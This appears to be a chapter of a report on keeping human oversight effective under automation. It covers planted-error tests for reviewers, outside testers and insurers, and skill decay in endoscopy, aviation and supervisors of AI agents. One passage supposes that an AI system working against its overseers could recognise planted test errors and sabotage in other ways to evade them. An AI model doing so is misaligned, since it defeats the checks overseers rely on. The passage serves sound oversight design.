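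### Gan and Gan's measurement protocol

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) sets out a way to measure what people can detect and how much an automated checking tool helps them. For programmers who review software changes with a fault-finding tool, for example, the protocol starts by specifying the class of fault they must catch, the time they have and the information they would still have if the tool stopped working. The tester then assembles new cases, some with planted faults and some with clean code, for which independent experts have settled the correct answers.

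The programmers review some cases with the tool and others without it, and the tester also scores the tool alone. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, people catch 50.0% of faults without the tool and 91.1% with it. The false alarm rate is 5% in both conditions, so d′ rises from 1.64 without the tool to 2.99 with it.

Gan and Gan square these figures to measure the tool's contribution, because in their model the squares of d′ add up when sources of evidence are independent. The square is 2.71 without the tool and 8.96 with it, so the tool adds 6.25. If the tool's d′ by itself is 2.5, the square root of 6.25, the programmers are making full use of it.

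If the programmers' d′ with the tool is instead only 2.5, they perform no better than the tool alone, although they can catch half the faults without it. They may be deferring to the tool, or they and the tool may be relying on the same evidence. The size of the shortfall doesn't show which. The comparison also works properly only if the tool gives a graded score, because a pass or fail result loses some of the tool's information.

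With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of the programmers' unaided d′ would be about 0.25, so a result of 1.64 would be consistent with a true value from about 1.15 to 2.14. Adding 300 clean cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16. That is enough to distinguish these programmers from a team with the same false alarm rate that catches 90% of faults, whose d′ would be 2.93. It may not be enough to detect a small decline, so Gan and Gan recommend repeating the test and pooling results across people.

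The tool also needs new tests. If its d′ falls on cases drawn from current work, it may have stopped detecting faults even though it still runs. Scoring the tool and the people separately would show which had got worse.

Gan and Gan present these as proposed tests, not a validated standard. They suggest planting mistakes in research by AI systems, such as a sign error or test data that has leaked into the training data, to test the people who review it. They also note that researchers who study how to contain untrustworthy AI systems already create simulated attacks, which could serve as planted errors for human auditors.

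In its test of permission prompts, Anthropic planted an error for people overseeing an AI agent, but it did so in a test environment, whereas the airport's screeners were checking real passengers' bags. The airport results show that an organisation can plant errors in live work for years, but we can't infer from them how well a bank's loan officers or a programmer's colleagues would do in the same kind of test.

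### Alert reviewers and artificial errors

Reviewers who know about a test may be unusually careful. An announced test on a single day is like checking the wire that conducts only when somebody checks it, because the result does not carry over to other days. If an office plants errors throughout the year at unpredictable times, the extra care becomes part of its ordinary oversight, and the measured hit rate is a fair estimate for as long as the testing continues. It is no longer a fair estimate if the office stops testing once it has a good result.

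Testing can also make people less careful. Buser and colleagues cite a warning that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that it has not planted anything. Frequent covert tests reduce this risk because the machine's message doesn't account for them. In an office, the tester can wait until the end of the week to reveal the planted errors, so that reviewers can't use the feedback to decide which cases to take seriously.

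Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined images from a large European airport. In about one in six images with a planted threat, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. Yet the paper estimates that without these flaws the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

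The choice of bag mattered more. When the researchers left out the tidier, simpler bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so an airport that plants threats in random bags will overestimate its chance of stopping one. It could plant more threats in cluttered bags, or use complete pictures of packed bags already checked for flaws. The second method would also let the airport show complete pictures without threats and count false alarms, but it works only where screeners can't see that the bag in front of them isn't the one in the picture.

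An AI system's output offers similar clues. If a tester changes an approval to a refusal but leaves the system's reasons for approval in place, an officer can catch the contradiction without understanding the application. Errors that the system made in the organisation's past work, and that somebody found only later, are better test material because they come with the reasoning that originally made them convincing. They are still a biased sample, because the errors that nobody found may be even harder to catch.

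Planting also makes errors less rare, and so probably easier to find. This is part of the purpose at airports, but it makes the measurement less accurate for an office that wants to know its ordinary hit rate. Adding 60 planted errors to Office A's 10,000 yearly cases would raise the share of wrong outputs from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The relative increase would be much greater in an office whose system was nearly perfect.

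The office can plant errors less often, but the test then takes longer. At one planted error per 100 cases, an office with 10,000 cases a year would take about seven months to plant 60. At one per 1,000, it would take six years, by which time the staff and the AI system would probably have changed. A practical compromise is to plant at the higher rate and treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

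The most serious limit is that planted errors measure detection only of the classes planted, as Gan and Gan stress. An officer who catches 60 misread salaries may still miss that the system is treating one ethnic group unfairly, because she might have to compare hundreds of files to see it. Testing more kinds of error helps, but it leaves fewer planted errors of each kind. If 60 planted errors are split evenly among six kinds, catching all ten of one kind would still be consistent with missing about a quarter of that kind.

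This limit matters even more if an AI system might act against its overseers. A system that recognised the usual planted errors could avoid those kinds of mistakes and make others instead. Gan and Gan accept that their framework does not model a system that chooses which errors to introduce, or when. A good result on planted errors is therefore stronger evidence about accidents than about deliberate sabotage.

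### Who should run the tests

The bank's own managers know the work well enough to write realistic cases, and only they can safely place them in the queue. But they may want a good result. They could plant obvious errors, choose quiet weeks or let staff learn which cases to expect. Even honest testers can let a test become too familiar. At the European airport, the average score on planted threats rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from recognizing repeated pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of its pictures each year, which may not have been enough.

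The temptation is stronger when the scores have consequences. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. If a bank's managers had similar targets, it would be unwise to let them choose the planted errors.

An insurer loses money when oversight fails, which could make it a good outside tester. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) argues that this depends on whether the insurer inspects the firms it covers. The argument extends Bauer's proposal that firms promise to pay customers if their oversight fails, a promise that costs a firm with poor reviewers more than one with good reviewers.

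Suppose two firms each promise to pay a customer €1 million if their oversight fails. The better firm expects to fail in 2% of contracts, so the promise costs it an average of €20,000 per contract. The worse one expects to fail in 10%, so it costs them €100,000. The difference of €80,000 may be enough to stop the worse firm from making the promise. Now suppose an insurer agrees to pay 90% of any claim, and charges both firms the same premium because it knows nothing about their reviewers. The firms still pay the other 10% themselves, so the difference between their costs falls to €8,000.

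With insurance, both firms can afford to promise ten times as much, but a promise of €10 million only brings the difference back to €80,000. The larger promise is no better at separating the good firm from the poor one, though it looks more reassuring to customers. If the insurer inspected both firms and set each premium according to the risk it found, the difference would be €800,000. So in Bauer's model, an insurer's money widens the range of contracts in which a given promise can separate good firms from poor ones only to the extent that the insurer inspects the firms.

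The model also predicts that an insurer left to itself won't inspect. Inspections cost money, and an insurer that discovers which firms are good can no longer overcharge them to cover the poor ones. Much of the benefit goes to the firms' customers, who don't pay the insurer. Bauer proposes a disclosure standard that would make the quality of an inspection visible, so that firms could pay for a better one. But if customers learn enough from the inspection itself, they no longer need the firm's promise.

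Bauer's results come from a theoretical model with assumed values, so they do not show how actual insurers behave. Bauer mentions inspections of training logs, staff rosters and drills in handling exceptions. Logs and rosters record a firm's means, and an insurer that checked only those could still cover reviewers who miss most errors. Drills come closer to testing reviewers' ability to catch errors, if the insurer chooses some of the cases and sees all of the results.

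It is probably best to divide the work between the bank and an outside tester who does not answer to its managers. The bank can build the safeguards and supply old cases, while the tester chooses the errors, decides when to plant them and scores the results. A regulator or insurer can then ask how many errors of each kind the tester planted, how many the officers caught, how many false alarms they raised and how many of their overrides took effect. The tester should also add some cases the bank has never seen, and should not leave their design to the bank's own AI model, which may miss the same errors.

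## How an ability that is not used fades

A bank that tests its loan officers by planting errors learns what they can do this year. By next year they may be able to do less, even if their authority, screens and workload stay the same. A French speaker keeps her French when she falls asleep, but she may lose much of it if she neither speaks nor reads it for twenty years. Her ability is distinct from its use, but use helps to maintain it. Skills differ in this way from a legal power such as section 35 of the Scotland Act, which still worked after more than two decades without use.

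An override record can hide the loss of ability. Officers who catch fewer errors also override less often, so their manager may think the AI system has improved.

An officer who reads every file and forms her own view practises finding errors, even in a month when she approves every decision. She gets no such practice if she approves files without reading them. Rare overrides therefore don't weaken the ability by themselves, but it can fade if officers stop doing the thinking that an override would require.

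### Bainbridge on operators who only watch

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of this danger. It is mainly about people who monitor automated industrial plants and must take control when the automation can't cope. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from her own last adjustment. And she usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine operation.

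Knowledge fades as well. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

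Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Some were keen to do so. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual.

### Colonoscopies without the AI system

A study of Polish doctors comes closer to measuring how skills change over time, which Bainbridge did not do. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without the system.

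Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before an AI system was introduced and in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

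Lost skill is only one possible explanation, because the study compared an earlier period with a later one and other things changed between them. The random dates would allow a fair comparison only between examinations with and without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. The endoscopists may also have been busier, since the data contain 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, including those with AI. They also knew when the system was off and may have looked less hard on those days, which would be a loss of effort or attention but not necessarily of skill.

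*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) reports that published letters have disputed the causal interpretation of the study, and that a correction restored a variable missing from the analysis. It is also unclear how much the decline mattered to patients. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, so they may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not rule out a rise or fall of about half in the number found per examination.

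A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
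|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI system was removed than before it was introduced. However, the inexperienced endoscopists were learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced endoscopists got no measurable benefit from the system, so they may never have relied on it.

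The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI use, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish interval runs from 11% to 47% lower. A drop of 15% or 20% would fit both intervals, although the measures differ. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not detect a decline confined to them.

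AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' unaided performance and found only the Polish study. A loss of skill within three months is therefore plausible but far from established.

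### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, although they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

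Gan and Gan cite a wider review which found that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks, and in tasks that demand accuracy, than in physical ones. This matters for people who check AI systems, because nearly all of their work is thinking. A loan officer who hasn't judged an application unaided for five years may have lost more skill than a pilot who hasn't landed by hand for as long.

Physical skill also has to be maintained. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. The study can't show that practice caused the difference, since better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, but it suggests that long experience is a poor substitute for recent practice.

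In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and was not well placed to determine how often they did it.

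### A simulation of better checkers and weaker staff

An organisation may let its staff's skill decline on purpose, because keeping it costs money. Gan and Gan model this choice for an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The model works in four steps:

1. Staff detect errors using three kinds of evidence: what anyone could see without special training, what their own expertise adds, and what the checker adds.
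2. Some of their expertise fades in each period unless practice and training replace it.
3. The organisation pays for the practice and training, and also bears all the harm from errors that get through. It chooses the amount of practice and training that makes the total cost lowest.
4. A better checker catches many of the errors that skilled staff would otherwise have caught. Extra skill then prevents less harm, so the organisation pays for less of it.

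The simulated results below assume that staff wrongly reject 5% of correct work. Each organisation has had a working checker for a long time before it fails:

| Simulated outcome | Weaker checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
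| Errors detected five periods later | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

People without the specialist training would detect 12.6% of the errors, so the staff with the better checker have lost most of the advantage that training gave them, though none of them has been careless. Averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation with the better checker misses 8.8% of errors and the other misses 15.0%. But these averages hold only if errors are no more common when the checker is down. An attacker who could choose when to strike would do so just after the better checker failed, when its staff miss 78.5% of errors.

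The result depends on the fourth step. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by producing warnings that only a specialist can interpret. A better tool of that kind might give the organisation a reason to train its staff more. Gan and Gan also find that the weakened staff could detect 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure if the organisation let them reject 20% of correct work instead of 5%. Allowing more false alarms would help if each one only delays a software change, but would help much less if a false alarm sends a patient to surgery.

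If an organisation promises to retrain staff after a failure, the training will come too late for the first decisions. Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, staff keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and new training takes effect after four periods. If staff start at 1, their skill over the first four decisions will be 1, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To still have a skill of 1 at the fourth decision, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. If training took eight periods to take effect, they would have to start at 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09.

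Staff who must still catch 50% of errors at the fourth decision would have to catch about 60% at the first. If they started at 50%, they would catch about 41% by the fourth. These figures use Gan and Gan's illustrative values, so a real organisation would have to measure how fast its own staff's skill fades. It could hold a smaller reserve if trainees were already due to finish, or if checking by hand during the failure kept the staff in practice.

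The simulated staff recover quickly because retraining starts at once and works well. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume instead that people need some existing skill to learn from practice. In their simulations, people who have lost nearly all their skill hardly recover even when the AI is taken away. Neither assumption is based on measurements of staff who relearned a task after relying on AI. Park and colleagues fitted their model to data from medicine and aviation, but in each case chose the rate of forgetting to match a single observed decline. They also treated a 38% failure rate among pilots on certain tasks as a 38% loss of ability, although a pilot who narrowly fails a task still has some of the ability it requires.

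### How reliability can reduce practice

Bauer asks how much work people must do themselves to keep their skill constant. The model gives the minimum share as:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here h is the share of cases that a person works through instead of approving the AI system's output, and π is the share of cases where the system fails. The erosion rate γ is how fast skill fades when people only approve outputs, and the learning rate φ is how fast they learn from cases where the system fails.

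In the model, people gain skill at the rate φπh, because they learn only from failures in cases they work through. They lose it at the rate γ(1 − h), because skill fades during the cases they only approve. Skill stays constant when these rates are equal, and solving φπh = γ(1 − h) for h gives the formula.

For radiology, Bauer uses γ = 0.45, φ = 0.40 and π = 0.10. If radiologists work through half of their cases, they gain 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.02 and lose 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, so their skill falls. To hold it constant, they would have to work through about 92% of cases themselves (h = 0.45/(0.04 + 0.45)). If the system improved and failed in only 5% of cases, the figure would rise to about 96%.

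These percentages come from a model with assumed rates, not from data on radiologists. They depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from a case the AI system gets right. Bauer calculates that if checking a correct output taught half as much as a failure, radiologists would need to work through only 67% of cases. If it taught as much, the system's reliability would make no difference. Bauer thinks people learn little from checking correct outputs, and cites the mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists. But that experiment measured their accuracy on particular images, not what they learned. The evidence from pilots also counts against the assumption, since those with recent practice flew better by hand, and they presumably got most of that practice on flights where nothing failed.

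Bauer's more modest point holds despite these doubts. People get practice at solving problems themselves when a system is unreliable, so their employer has to arrange that practice when the system rarely fails.

Employers may not want to give workers enough practice to keep their skills. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, developed the skill equation that Bauer uses and asked how much a firm would involve workers in tasks that AI does better. They found that involvement can be highest when the AI is moderately reliable, because an AI that fails often is barely worth using and workers have nothing to stay ready for if it never fails. In Bauer's model, however, workers need more practice to keep a skill as the AI becomes more reliable, so a firm may cut practice when its workers need more of it.

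Workers can also take their skills to another employer, which makes training them less profitable. Singh and colleagues find that firms therefore offer less practice if workers care little about what a job teaches them. If workers care a lot, firms may offer them more practice to attract them, especially if they are already highly skilled.

### Overseers of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's concern to people who supervise AI agents, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who approves an agent's work gets less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and finding faults herself. As those skills weaken, she judges the agent's plans less accurately and approves more of them. If the agent's developers treat her approvals as a sign of success, they may train it to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that she checks even less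 carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a possible feedback loop, not an observed one. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports or covers short-term effects. The slogan also overstates the argument, because the harm comes from approving work without thinking it through. An overseer who regularly diagnoses an agent's mistakes may stay in practice or even improve.

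The design of the tool seems to matter too. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which school students solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but, once the tutor was gone, scored below classmates who had never used it. According to Park and colleagues, students whose tutor gave hints but no direct answers did not show this decline.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent carries out a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotating between assisted and unassisted work.

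### Minimum practice and simulators

Some safety rules already require recent practice. Gan and Gan report that a reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators must also pass a test every year and practise specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

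The pilots' rule is easy to check but covers little. Three take-offs and landings don't show whether a pilot can keep track of her position without a map display, the kind of task that gave Casner's pilots trouble. The reactor rules are stronger because they add a test to the required hours. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI systems: a minimum number of cases without the checker, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base that minimum on how many errors staff need to catch, not on hours worked.

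Ordinary work may not be the best way to practise. A loan officer who handles a hundred applications unaided might find only one or two with a serious problem, but a trainer could give her twenty of these in an afternoon and tell her immediately what she missed. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. For work with documents or images, the simulator can simply be a collection of old cases with the AI system's answers hidden.

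Bainbridge thought simulators were necessary where operators could not practice on the real system, but identified several limits. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. Practice in advance also cannot teach operators the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Even a very skilled programmer who suddenly has to take over from an AI agent would likewise need time to find out what it has done.

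Staff can probably keep a skill through simulation in place of much routine work, provided that their employer regularly tests them on new cases without the AI. Gan and Gan propose a study that could measure the effect of training. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order, and some would also be randomly assigned extra training. Repeated tests without the tool would then show whether the teams' performance fell and whether the extra training prevented this.

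### When an organisation can let a skill go

Keeping every skill would be wasteful. Few offices need staff who can do long division quickly, because another calculator is always available. AI can also save more lives than the lost skill would have. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, summarised one side of the debate over the Polish study as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

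Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a hospital gets that benefit in 9,800 of 10,000 colonoscopies, and in the other 200, when the system is down, its endoscopists' detection rate is 6 points lower than it used to be. The AI would help the hospital find adenomas in about 794 more patients, and the lost skill would cause it to miss them in 12. On these figures, the hospital should use the AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that more recent studies of ordinary care have questioned the benefit, so it may be smaller in practice, but it would have to be very small to reverse the conclusion.

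The same expert replied that a biased AI system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The calculation above assumes that the hospital knows when the system is down. If the system keeps running but starts to miss one kind of growth, the hospital needs someone or something that can notice the problem. Endoscopists who have lost the skill of finding such growths may not be able to.

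Letting a skill fade is safest when a failure would be obvious and waiting would do little harm. Bainbridge made a similar distinction between a process that people can shut down cheaply and an aircraft in flight, which somebody has to keep flying. A bank whose loan system breaks down can often postpone its decisions for a day. Gan and Gan add that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second, independent checker or can bring in outside experts in time. Those experts would need to have kept in practice.
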